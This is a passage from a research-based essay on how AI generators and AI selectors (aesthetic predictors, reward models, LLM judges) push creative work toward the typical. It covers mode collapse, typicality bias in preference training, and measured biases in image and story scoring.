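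The announcement gives no evidence that the Murch agent cuts like Murch, and there is reason to doubt it, since anyone who learned only from his finished films would not see the takes and scenes he rejected. The list also includes Roger Deakins, a cinematographer, and Denis Villeneuve, a director, whose films were cut by other people. If the imitations did work, a choice of agents might produce more varied cuts than a single house style, but everyone who chose Murch would be relying on the same taste. An agent built from an editor's own rules would at least start from that editor's preferences.

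### Photographs and screenplays

Photographers call the first round of selection culling. Culling software commonly groups near-identical frames and flags blurred pictures or closed eyes. A photographer is unlikely to miss an accidental picture of the floor, but might prefer the frame in which the bride is laughing with her eyes shut. Whether to hide that frame is a matter of taste. Personal taste probably matters most among similar pictures, so it is especially relevant when a program picks one frame from each group. The photographer can open the group and choose another, but that means repeating some of the culling.

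In film development, software can assess a project before filming begins. Zalipour (2026), in *AI at the greenlight*, traces commercial script analysis to companies such as ScriptBook, whose system was trained on more than 6,500 screenplays with known box-office results. In 2020 Warner Bros announced a deal to use a rival system, Cinelytic, to help executives with budgets and release plans. The studio presented the system as an aid to human judgement.

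Zalipour saw one of these systems in use as co-writer of *Come Together*, a drama about a Syrian surgeon who arrives in New Zealand as a refugee. In 2022 the film's German producer submitted the script to Largo.ai, a Swiss company, and received charts of its genre, likely audience, comparable films, casting options and expected income. The system predates current language models, so its mistakes are weak evidence of what a 2026 model would do with the same script.

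Only some of the results matched the team's own view of the film. For three racist male characters, the system proposed actors of Pacific Island and American backgrounds, apparently because they had the right build and shaved heads. For a New Zealand nurse, it suggested foreign actors of the right age who had played nurses before. It also gave the script about 6% for science fiction and 14% for horror, although Zalipour says it contains neither. The nine genre figures add up to about 170%, so they can't be shares of one script. If they are separate probabilities, the error may be smaller than it looks, because 14% means the system rated the script as unlikely to be horror.

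Zalipour's larger worry is that comparisons with past successes push scripts toward familiar forms. The reports noted, for example, that the first act was longer than average. The writers had intended this, and they made no changes to the script in response to the reports. This is only one production, and Zalipour had a personal stake in the script, but it is a documented case of people ignoring standardising advice. A financier comparing 50 scripts, with no attachment to any particular first act, might find such advice harder to ignore.

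### What publishers use AI for

The best recent evidence on book publishing comes from interviews by *WIRED* magazine in October 2026. Staff at HarperCollins, Simon & Schuster and Hachette described pressure to adopt AI. IBTimes UK's *Publishers Accused of Using AI Behind the Scenes* (2026) lists the reported uses as marketing material, publicity copy and routine communications. The A.V. Club's *How AI tools are souring relationships between publishers and authors* summarises a second *WIRED* feature, in which one author complained that marketing copy contained invented quotations from their novel. Other authors suspected that publishers were using AI for revisions. Macmillan had encouraged staff to use a chatbot called NOA for emails, market research, brainstorming and performance goals, then phased it out.

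Choosing manuscripts isn't among these documented tasks. The closest evidence is a Macmillan vice president's statement to *WIRED* that the company's leaders had not directed anyone to use Google's Gemini in any part of the publishing process, including to assess submission letters from agents. An editor could still paste those letters into a chatbot without telling anyone. In *The Bookseller*, Pan Macmillan's account of its own AI use emphasises targeted marketing, reaching more readers and getting books to market faster. This is a company describing itself, but its account is consistent with the staff interviews.

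Publishers use AI to screen manuscripts for signs of AI writing. Friedman (2026), in *Early Drafts and Process Notes Prove Little to Nothing*, describes an author whose agent dropped her after a British publisher ran her novel through the detection program Pangram. She offered 11 drafts, character notes and plot plans as proof that she had written it herself, but the suspicion remained. Friedman doubts such records can settle the matter, because a writer can use AI at every stage of revision. Penguin Random House has said openly that it uses detection software.

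A detector used in this way is an AI selector, but it selects by the origin of the prose rather than its quality. If AI-written novels resemble one another more than human ones do, rejecting them could even make the list more varied. But the detector may also flag people who write in a similar style. Friedman notes that Pangram says it would rather miss AI text than wrongly accuse a human writer, which should reduce that risk but not remove it.

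## Why AI generators produce typical work

Short stories written by AI can be very alike. For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) asked each of four models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI, to write a story 5,000 times, with no further instructions. Just over half of the 20,000 stories included a lighthouse, and more than a quarter had someone called Elias. At least one of just eleven words, including "keeper", "clockmaker" and the names Mara and Elara, appeared in 88.3% of the stories. Elias appeared about 900 times as often as in a collection of 2,700 recent novels. The researchers used smaller models to save money, but they report the same patterns in larger models from the same families.

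These stories are certainly similar to what other users would get, but they are unlike most human stories, since few novelists write about lighthouse keepers called Elias. Work that is typical of AI generators can therefore be unusual in literature as a whole.

### From prediction to mode collapse

A language model begins as a base model, which learns from a huge body of text to predict the next token (a word or part of one). After "Time is a", it might give "river" a probability of 30% and "thief" 5%. To write, the software draws one token after another at random according to these probabilities. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens. If a base model had learned its data perfectly, its stories would be about as varied as those in the data. Common kinds of story would come up often, but many of the stories would still be unusual.

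Base models are awkward to use because they continue text instead of answering requests, so someone who asks for a story may get a list of other writing exercises. Companies therefore add instruction tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Preference training then makes highly rated answers more probable. After this training, models often concentrate on a few answers even when many others would be acceptable. Researchers call this loss of variety mode collapse.

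Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, measured this loss in Tulu 3, a family of models whose developers released a version from each stage of training. The models continued poems from the same openings, and the researchers scored the diversity of the continuations as one minus their average cosine similarity. The score roughly halved at each stage, from 45.4% for the base model to 20.8% after instruction tuning and 10.8% after preference training.

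### The typicality-bias argument

Zhang and colleagues attribute much of the loss in preference training to the people who rate the answers. Psychologists have long found that people like things that are familiar and easy to process. A rater who reads two equally good poems may therefore lean slightly toward the more ordinary one. If $y$ is an answer to some request, the reward it earns is

$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

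Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the answer's real quality and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is its probability under the base model, which serves as a measure of typicality. The strength of the bias is $\alpha$. Preference training looks for new probabilities, $\pi$, that earn a high average reward without moving too far from the base model:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) \; - \; \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

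The second sum measures how far the new probabilities have moved, and $\beta$ is the penalty for moving. At the best solution, shifting a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the total. That requires $r(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$ to be the same for every answer, which means

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Putting the biased reward into this formula turns the $\alpha$ term into an extra power of the base probability:

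$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1 + \alpha/\beta} \; e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}$$

When several answers are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them and cancels out. Training then raises their base probabilities to the power $1 + \alpha/\beta$ and rescales them to add up to 1. Without any bias, the power is 1 and training leaves these probabilities unchanged.

Three equally good openings for a ghost story might have base probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If $\alpha$ equals $\beta$, the power is 2. Squaring the probabilities gives 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, and dividing each by their sum, 0.38, gives the middle column below. The last column shows the probabilities when the bias is three times as strong.

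| | Base model | Power 2 | Power 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening A | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.87 |
| Opening B | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| Opening C | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Chance that two writers get the same opening | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.76 |

The raters see no difference in quality between the openings, yet A gains at the expense of the others. An unusual opening can still win, but it has to be better than it would without the bias. At power 2, C needs twice the quality advantage over A that it would otherwise need to become equally likely.

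To check whether raters have this bias, Zhang and colleagues compared 6,874 pairs of answers with the same score for correctness from HelpSteer, a collection of rated responses. The more probable answer in each pair tended to score higher for helpfulness. They estimated $\alpha$ at 0.57 using one base model to measure typicality and 0.65 using another, each with a margin of 0.07.

This is good evidence that $\alpha$ is above zero, but correctness is only part of quality. A clearly written answer may be both more probable and more helpful, in which case some of the estimated bias is a reasonable preference for clarity. The estimates also don't give the exponent in the formula, because they use log-probability per token, whereas the derivation uses the log-probability of the whole answer, and because $\beta$ differs between training runs.

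### Whether the narrowing starts earlier

Some variety disappears before raters are involved, so they can't be responsible for that loss. Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* that the answers a model gives most often are already present in the base model, and that later training mostly brings them out. They sampled 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended requests from four models at successive stages of training. After instruction tuning alone, the answers to most requests already had an average similarity above 0.7, and later stages raised it only modestly.

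They then trained a base model on about 950 ordinary examples plus 30 metaphors, none of which concerned their five test topics. For most of the topics, the model still used certain comparisons more often than others. Next they added one deliberately odd food metaphor per topic, such as time as a sandwich. The model still compared time to a river in 48% of its answers, and none of the food metaphors became common. A single example of a comparison that the model already tended to make raised that comparison to between 48% and 92% of answers, while the sandwich metaphor needed five to seven copies to become common.

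These experiments used one fairly small model and one kind of task. Their results also fit the typicality formula better than they first appear to, because the formula too starts from the base model's most likely outputs and makes them even more likely. The disagreement is over how much of that increase comes from raters, which probably varies between models. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) cites work by Karouzos and colleagues in which some model families lost most variety during instruction tuning and others during preference training. Formatting may contribute too. *The Price of Format* (Yun, An and colleagues) found that the fixed markers chat models use to separate speakers also restrict what the models write.

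Neither account easily explains the name Elias. The Allen Institute publishes the training data for its OLMo 3 model, so Hamilton and Mimno could search it for the name. Elias occurs about three times per million words in published novels and about as rarely in the text used to train the base model. It occurs 53 times per million words in the stories used for later training, but 2,428 times per million in the generated stories. Only 3,053 of the 78,958 stories in the later training data contain any of the 11 words.

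Those words do become more common from stage to stage, appearing in 3% of the stories used for instruction tuning, 8% of the preferred stories in preference training and 11% of those in the final stage. Preference data may therefore have played a part, although the words are still far too rare there for frequency alone to explain the output. Hamilton and Mimno suggest, but haven't tested, that the model learned to avoid copyrighted characters and adult material, which fill much of the training fiction, and was left with harmless subjects such as lighthouses. Their study also didn't measure how probable Elias is after a request for a story, and the formula depends on that rather than on how often the name appears in text generally.

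### Similar answers from different companies

Writers who use different AI products may still get similar ideas. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested more than 70 models on 100 open-ended requests taken from real conversations, concentrating on 25 of the models. Each model answered each request 50 times. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to a request had an average similarity above 0.8. Average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked to describe a range of phone cases, models from OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek both produced the phrase "sleek, without compromising". The paper won a best paper award at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference (University of Washington Allen School, 2026).

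*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) shows that those similarity figures look more alarming than they should. Jiang and colleagues compared their pairs only with pairs of answers to unrelated requests, which score around 0.1. Schaeffer and colleagues looked at pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, about the same as the lower averages between companies, and between 20% and 32% of them scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs did so two to three times as often, so some convergence remains.

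Counting the metaphors directly avoids the problem with embeddings. A river appears in 90% of the 2,150 time metaphors that Schaeffer and colleagues obtained from the original study, and in 80.5% of 750 from newer models. "Time is a weaver", which Jiang and colleagues had described as a second cluster, accounts for only 3.3% of the original set. The rest are various rarer comparisons. Metaphors for time were among the least varied of those for the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, but nobody knows how often they would do so today if given the same request. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to find out from online workers, but suspected that most of the submissions came from language models and dropped the comparison.

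Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, do have a human comparison. They gave 102 people and 22 models, all from 2024 or earlier, three standard creativity tests:

- In the Alternative Uses Task, they listed creative uses for a book, a fork, a table, a hammer and a pair of trousers.
- In Forward Flow, they wrote a chain of up to 20 words, each prompted by the one before.
- In the Divergent Association Task, they listed ten words as unrelated to one another as possible.

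The models matched or beat the people on individual originality, but their answers were much more alike as a group, even when Wenger and Kenett kept only one model from each of seven companies. Instructing the models to be more creative increased variety slightly, though not to the human level. An advantage of using short lists is that shared habits of phrasing barely affect the score, but such lists are very different from fiction, where phrasing matters a good deal.

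Answers from different companies' models have become more alike as the models have become more capable. For *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) gave the alternative-uses test and Jiang and colleagues' 100 requests to 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. They compared only models that came from different companies and had similar release dates. The average distance between answers (one minus cosine similarity) fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40 on alternative uses, but only from about 0.34 to 0.32 on the 100 requests. The researchers repeated the analysis 1,000 times, varying which models represented each company, and the trend was downward every time.

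The direction is therefore fairly certain for this measure, but the larger fall may have more than one cause. Each model's whole list of uses was encoded as a single text, and Liu and Shu's work on Reddit comments showed how much length alone can raise similarity. Patel and colleagues leave checks on length to future work.

Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) reach a different conclusion about the trend in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* by tracking five model families from 2024 to 2026 on 25 measures of content, vocabulary, grammar, layout and style. Whole-text embeddings again showed the families converging. But differences between models grew on 14 of the 21 measures that changed significantly, while individual models became more repetitive on 17 of 22.

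The researchers also placed 18 recent models on a scale where 1 means that two models' answers are as similar as two answers from the same model, and 0 means that they are as different as random answers. The models scored 0.91 on embedding similarity but 0.34 on a measure of shared phrases. The researchers summarise this as models saying similar things in different words. Several of the 25 measures cover headings, lists and stock openings, and differences in those would not help an editor who keeps receiving the same plot. But the models also differed in wording and in the details of what they said, so switching products does make some difference.

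### Asking for variety

Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy called Verbalized Sampling, which needs no new training. The prompt asks the model for five responses, each with its probability. A request for one joke about coffee tends to produce the most typical joke, but a request for a spread of jokes should produce a typical spread, which is more varied. Users can also ask for only improbable responses.

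In one test, the stories had to begin "Without a goodbye". Three stories from ordinary prompting all opened with a woman called Elara vanishing, leaving her side of the bed cold. The stories from the new prompt involved a friend's email about moving to Patagonia, the last star in the universe going out, and a DJ collapsing at his turntables.

Across poems, stories and jokes, Verbalized Sampling raised measured diversity to between 1.6 and 2.1 times that of ordinary prompting. With the Tulu model, it retained 66.8% of the base model's diversity after preference training, compared with 23.8% for ordinary prompting. People also rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

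| Task | One response at a time | Five at a time | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all the improvement came from asking for five at once. The probabilities seem to matter more for poems and stories. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that the method did no better than asking a model for many answers, and sometimes did worse. However, its tests used short questions with many valid answers, which are more like the jokes than the poems and stories. The basic version of the method also lowered quality somewhat, according to the language model that graded it, though less in larger models.

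More varied text doesn't always contain more ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues had models write metaphors as a poet known for startling imagery. The embeddings became much more spread out, and the most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, an increase that could have been due to chance.

Banning a model's usual choices has its own problems, as *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) found for character names. Across 20 models and four languages, two characters picked at random from a model's stories shared a name 7.3% of the time, as if the model had only about 14 equally common names to choose from. Giving the models a list of forbidden names led them to repeat new ones instead, and more than halved the share of names that real people have.

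One method has the model write the story with blanks for the names, then propose five sets of names with probabilities. Software picks a set, giving less weight to names the model has already used often. This cut the rate of shared names to 0.4%, and most of the names still sounded natural. The method works because names are easy to count and replace. A plot can't be replaced in the same way once the story is written.

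### Training toward a target

Skobelev and colleagues show that further training can make a model's answers more or less varied. They take the chance that two of the model's answers to the same request match, as in the last row of the ghost-story table, and divide it by the same chance for the people the model is meant to imitate. If readers' own openings matched 38% of the time, the power-2 model would score 0.50 ÷ 0.38, or about 1.3. A score above 1 means the model is too repetitive, and a score below 1 means it is too varied.

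They tested four models on questions from three large social surveys. Three of the four began with typical scores between 1.6 and 2.9. After fine-tuning on enough real responses, all four came close to 1. On programming problems, where the researchers compared the structure of solutions, the models began between 0.74 and 1.64 and moved toward 1 from both sides. The mathematics supports this. If $C(p)$ is the chance of a match among people's answers and $C(q)$ the chance among the model's, then

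$$|C(p) - C(q)| \leq \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)}$$

where the right-hand side depends on how badly the model predicts people's answers. A model that predicts them almost perfectly must repeat itself about as often as people do.

Skobelev and colleagues didn't test fiction, and their result guarantees only as much variety as the training examples contain. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary instruction tuning made stories less varied as the number of examples grew. Larger base models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones, but less varied stories after instruction tuning. The two papers are compatible if the usual instruction data is narrow, because a model that fits narrow data more closely will write more narrowly. A magazine that fine-tuned a model on its back catalogue could expect at most the variety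 of that catalogue.

Springer and colleagues reduce the loss of variety from instruction tuning by separating what a text is about from how to write it. They add labels, such as topic and action, to the documents that train the base model. During instruction tuning, the model learns to write from these labels, but its tendency to pick one label over another doesn't change. When asked for a story, the model first draws a set of labels and then writes to fit them. A small model trained this way recovered about 85% of the variety in stories that instruction tuning normally removes. The labels have to be in place when the base model is trained, so companies that build models can use the method, but writers who use those models can't.

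## How AI selectors score work, and what they favour

An editor who rejects every AI-written story can still end up with a conventional magazine if the software that ranks the submissions scores familiar work above unusual work of equal quality. Whether the software does this depends on how it produces its scores and whose judgements it was trained on.

### Three kinds of selector

An aesthetic predictor gives a picture a single score for beauty. The best known is the LAION-Aesthetics predictor, which the non-profit LAION released in 2022 to pick out attractive images for training generators. It first uses an encoder called CLIP to turn the picture into an embedding, $x$. In the simplest design, it then multiplies each number in the embedding by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant:

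$$s = w \cdot x + b$$

Training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ so that the score $s$ comes as close as possible to the average rating, from 1 to 10, that people gave each training image. The weights are the same for every picture, so if one number in the embedding rose with photographic realism and had a positive weight, realism would raise the score of a portrait and of an abstract painting alike.

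Averages also hide disagreement. Suppose five people give a stark portrait 9 and a garish collage 2, five others do the reverse, and all ten give a sunset 7. The portrait and the collage both average 5.5, so the sunset wins, although it is nobody's favourite. This matters especially for unusual work. Taylor, Agnew and colleagues point out in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) that in the largest set of ratings behind the LAION predictor, the photographs that divided voters most tended to be unconventional.

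A reward model learns from comparisons instead. People see two works and pick the better one, and the model learns to give every work a score, $r$, that predicts their choices. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i} + e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}$$

The probability that one work is chosen over another depends only on the gap between their scores. Equal scores give each work a 50% chance of being chosen, a gap of 0.45 gives the higher one 61%, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Training adjusts the model so that the formula makes the choices people made as probable as possible. If the ten people above compared their three pictures in pairs, every contest would end five to five and all three pictures would get the same score. That is fairer to the portrait and the collage than averaging, but a single score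 per picture still can't show that two groups want different things.

An LLM judge is a general language model that is given instructions and the work, and returns a grade or picks the better of two works. Many judges favour whichever work comes first, so careful users show each pair in both orders and average the results. If a judge gives story X a 70% chance of being better when X comes first and a 30% chance when it comes second, the average is 50%, which means the judge favoured the first position but neither story.

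### How a slight leaning grows

A selector that only slightly favours conventional work can still produce a very conventional shortlist. Suppose half the stories in a pile are conventional and half are unusual, both halves are equally good on average, and quality follows a bell curve. The selector judges quality perfectly but adds a bonus of half a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) to every conventional story's score. The editor takes only the story with the top score. The middle column below shows how often that story is conventional.

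| Stories in the pile | Ordinary spread of quality | Half that spread |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64% | 76% |
| 10 | 70% | 86% |
| 100 | 78% | 94% |

The winner of a large pile has a score at the far end of the bell curve, which few stories reach without the bonus. In the last column, the bonus is the same but the stories are closer in quality, as ten drafts from one generator or the last few stories on an editor's desk might be. The bonus then decides nearly every contest. These figures assume that scores follow a bell curve. If extreme scores are more common, the effect of the bonus grows more slowly with the size of the pile. Even so, a selector's average preference in head-to-head tests will often understate its effect on which stories are chosen.

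### Whose taste the LAION predictor learned

Taylor and colleagues traced the predictor's training data. About 60% of its 428,632 images are photographs from DPChallenge, an English-language competition site whose members rated them between 2002 and 2012. Another 34% are early AI-generated images rated by AI enthusiasts, the 50 most active of whom supplied 87.4% of the ratings. The remaining 6% are images from the web, rated by 18 volunteers. Christoph Schuhmann, LAION's founder, built the predictor alone and said in a video that he chose the mix of data by his own taste. He also asked for volunteers to improve it, but LAION had released no successor by January 2026.

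The ratings don't all measure the same thing, either. DPChallenge members scored photographs against a theme, such as skyscapes, and pictures on themes like fear tended to get lower marks. The predictor uses those marks as a measure of how much people liked a picture in general.

Taylor and colleagues ran the predictor on 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York to find out what it favours. Only 177 scored 6.5 or more, a common threshold for high quality. They included 72 oil paintings, 60 Japanese woodblock prints and 26 watercolours. No Egyptian, Islamic, or Greek and Roman work reached the threshold, nor did any work from the department that covers Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania.

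The researchers attribute this to a western view of art, but acknowledge that the predictor may simply favour flat, figurative pictures. That seems to matter a lot, since only one of the museum's 37,709 images of European sculpture and decorative arts reached 6.5. The results for WikiArt, an online collection of mostly modern western paintings, avoid that problem, and there the predictor clearly favoured realistic scenes.

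| Works in WikiArt | Number | Scoring 6.5 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 4,602 | 539 |
| Landscapes | 13,358 | 505 |
| Abstract paintings | 4,968 | 0 |
| Édouard Cortès, painter of French street scenes | 214 | 208 |
| Pablo Picasso | 762 | 1 |
| Salvador Dalí | 479 | 0 |

The predictor's main use is filtering training data, where a narrow selection is harder to notice than it would be in a picture editor's shortlist. Stability AI trained the earliest versions of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on images the predictor had filtered, so the predictor had removed some kinds of picture before any user typed a request. Companies now disclose little about their training data, so outsiders can't tell how much the predictor has influenced current generators.

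### Ugly on purpose

Image reward models have a harder task when someone wants a picture that breaks the usual rules. *Position* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2026) argues that aligning every generator to one general idea of beauty narrows artistic expression. For the study, a language model rewrote 300 ordinary image captions to request features that raters normally mark down, such as poor lighting, clashing colours or blur. Generators then made one picture from each original caption and another from its rewritten version. Given the rewritten caption, a reward model that follows the request should score the second picture higher.

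HPSv3, a recent reward model, chose correctly only 38% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The others usually chose correctly, from 57% of the time for its predecessor HPSv2.1 to 85% for PickScore. The paper's general claim that reward models penalise such pictures therefore fits HPSv3 much better than the rest. But two older models that only match images to text, with no training on preferences, scored 91% and 97%. Since several of the reward models were built from versions of these, preference training seems to have made them worse at this task.

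HPSv3 also favoured happy faces, even when the caption described a negative emotion. When the caption described anger, it chose the angry version of a picture over a happy version of the same picture 19% of the time. The figures were 32% for fear and 44% for sadness.

Real photographs also scored lower than AI images. Guo and colleagues collected 2,928 photographs that deliberately used effects such as grain or motion blur, and had a generator make a clean picture of each subject. Although the caption specified the effect, HPSv3 scored the clean picture 5.9 points higher on average, on a scale that runs roughly from 0 to 15. It gave Edvard Munch's *The Scream* 5.23, while polished AI images can reach 10 to 15. About 10,000 paintings averaged 5.86, below the averages of most modern generators. This comparison is less controlled than the photograph test because the paintings and the AI images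 had different captions.

How HPSv3's developers gathered their data probably explains part of this. Raters first had to agree closely with professional artists, and the developers trained only on pairs where the raters' agreement gave more than 95% confidence in the answer. This removes careless ratings, but also pairs on which people's tastes differ.

### Familiar animals and attractive faces

AI scorers can favour a familiar picture even when it contains a plain mistake. In *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics*, Roy, Bhatia and Eger (2026) built pairs of pictures to be judged on how well they matched a caption, not on which was nicer. In each pair, the correct picture shows an unusual member of a category and the incorrect one shows a typical member. One caption calls for an animal beside a pond, with a single small branch behind it. The correct picture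 has a cockroach and one branch, and the other has a cat but gets the branch wrong.

| Who chose | Animals | People | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority | 91% | 86% | 82% |
| CLIPScore, which matches images to text | 25% | 28% | 32% |
| PickScore | 32% | 34% | 31% |
| ImageReward | 52% | 48% | 62% |
| GPT-5 as judge | 56% | 51% | 54% |

A scorer that couldn't count branches would be right about half the time, so results near 30% suggest a bias toward the familiar animal. The GPT-5 results are harder to interpret, because Roy and colleagues counted ties as failures and because poor counting could also explain figures close to 50%. They then trained their own scorer on similar pairs, and it chose correctly in 91% to 98% of cases. Despite this accuracy, its choices agreed only weakly with people's on individual pairs.

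With faces, the bias starts with human raters. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) asked 47 people to rank sets of four faces, telling them that all were AI-generated when half were real photographs. Even between two real photographs, people tended to rank the face they found more attractive higher. This happened when they were asked to judge image quality, and more strongly when they were asked for their aesthetic preference.

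Mannering and colleagues then edited 40 facial features one at a time and measured how the scores changed. In four of five reward models, attractiveness correlated more strongly with the score than any other feature did, at 0.49 to 0.68. The exception was ImageReward, where the correlation was 0.30. Its raters were told to judge accuracy and image quality rather than what they liked. The LAION predictor showed no clear pattern.

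In the same experiments, the researchers asked generators for "a photo of an unattractive face" and then made 20 small adjustments to each picture's starting point, each aimed at a higher HPSv2.1 score. On a scale from 0 to 1, estimated attractiveness rose from 0.15 to 0.87 with one generator and from 0.49 to 0.69 with another. Adjusting a picture step by step optimises more strongly for the score than picking from a finished batch, but both methods reward whatever the scorer favours.

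These scorers seem to favour the conventionally pleasing rather than the average, since attractive faces aren't the most common faces and few photographs look like a Cortès street scene. This preference can be reduced once somebody has measured it. When Mannering and colleagues corrected HPSv3's scores for attractiveness, the scores' correlation with attractiveness fell from 0.33 to 0.09 on one generator's faces. Applying the same correction to "conventional" in general would first require deciding how to measure it.

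### Judges of stories and advertisements

*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) is the most direct test of an LLM judge on written work. It used 100 stories that people had posted on Reddit and 20 from each of five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Human readers and a judge, Llama 3.3 70B, graded the stories from 1 to 5 on 11 qualities without knowing who had written them. The judge graded each quality in a separate request, so that a high mark for fluency couldn't influence the mark for originality.

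| Quality | People: human stories | People: AI stories | Judge: human stories | Judge: AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |

Human readers saw little difference between the AI and human stories, and scored the AI stories reliably higher only for elaboration and authenticity, which here meant a genuine personal voice. The AI judge, Llama, scored the AI stories higher on all 11 qualities. Tutone and colleagues call this self-preference, but Llama had written none of the stories, so it is better described as a bias towards a style that many models share. Llama also gave all 100 AI stories full marks for creativity, so those marks can't be used to choose among them. On the human stories, its marks for surprise were almost unrelated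 to the readers' marks.

Across the whole set, the judge gave lower marks to text it found harder to predict, most clearly for novelty and originality. Readers also showed a weak preference for more predictable text, perhaps because very unpredictable prose can be hard to follow.

This evidence comes from one judge and a small human baseline, with about 2.2 ratings per story. More than 90% of the readers were native Italian speakers, and an Italian version of every story was available. A language model had translated the human stories, which may have removed some of the features that distinguished them as human writing.

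LLM judges don't always prefer machine writing. In *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had an LLM judge grade 150 plot summaries by people and 150 by models from 2024 or earlier. It gave the human plots 2.69 on average and the machine plots 2.02. The older models' plots were probably weaker than anything in the Italian study, which may fully explain the gap. Lu and colleagues also found that judges were unreliable, giving consistent verdicts in only 40% of cases when the same evaluation was repeated three times.

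Professionals' choices are the better standard for commercial work. For *Creativity Benchmark*, Bhat, Browne and Bingemann (2025) collected 11,012 comparisons from 678 people in advertising and marketing, who chose between two models' ideas for the same brand. They used a Bradley–Terry analysis of these choices to rank 16 models. Three LLM judges then compared the same pairs under three sets of instructions and for three types of task, which gave 27 machine rankings to compare with the human ones.

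The rank correlations between the AI judges and the professionals (Spearman's, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation) ranged from 0.04 to 0.63, and 16 of the 27 were 0.35 or less. Instructions made a large difference. On one task, different instructions raised GPT-4o's correlation with the professionals from 0.17 to 0.52. Several AI judges also ranked OpenAI's o3 near the top, while the professionals placed it around the middle.

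These numbers may understate how good the judges are. The professionals themselves saw little difference between the models, and the best model beat the worst in only about 61% of contests. When 16 models are that close, their order is partly luck, and even an excellent judge would struggle to reproduce it. The results concern which model is better overall, and don't show how often a judge would pick the same idea as a creative director. The researchers work for a commercial vendor, Springboards.ai, and the judges they used were models from 2024 and 2025.

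### Whether training gives judges a taste for the predictable

Preference training makes models write more predictably, partly because of typicality bias. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, tested whether this training also makes them reward predictable writing by others. They followed two families of small open models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, from base model to finished assistant. Each model has 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. Every version wrote stories for ten prompts and judged 200 pairs of stories by the other family.

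They measured predictability with a surprise score, the average of $-\log p$ over all the tokens in a story, where $p$ is the probability that a base model gave to each token. A lower score means a more predictable story. For each judge, they then estimated how its choices depended on surprise and length:

$$p_x = a + b\,(S_x - S_y) + c\,(\log L_x - \log L_y)$$

Here $p_x$ is the judge's probability of choosing story $x$ over story $y$, $S$ is the surprise score and $L$ is the length. A negative $b$ means the judge favours the more predictable story. If this bias grew during training, $b$ would become more negative at each stage.

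Training made the models' stories more predictable, as expected. Measured by a base model from the other family, the trained versions' stories were less surprising than their own base model's, by 7% to 9% for OLMo-2 and 24% to 25% for Zephyr. Training barely changed how the models judged stories. When they were asked which story was better, $b$ went from −0.057 to −0.069 in OLMo-2 and moved the other way in Zephyr, from +0.024 to +0.076. The estimated preference for the more predictable story never grew by as much as one percentage point.

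The estimates are imprecise because they rest on only ten prompts. The data are consistent with an increase of up to 2.7 points on an average pair, and about 5 on the pairs that differed most. An extra 2.7 points would noticeably favour conventional work, though far less than critics fear. On the assumptions behind the earlier table, it would raise conventional work's chance of winning an even contest from 50% to 52.7%, and the best of 100 would be conventional about 56% of the time.

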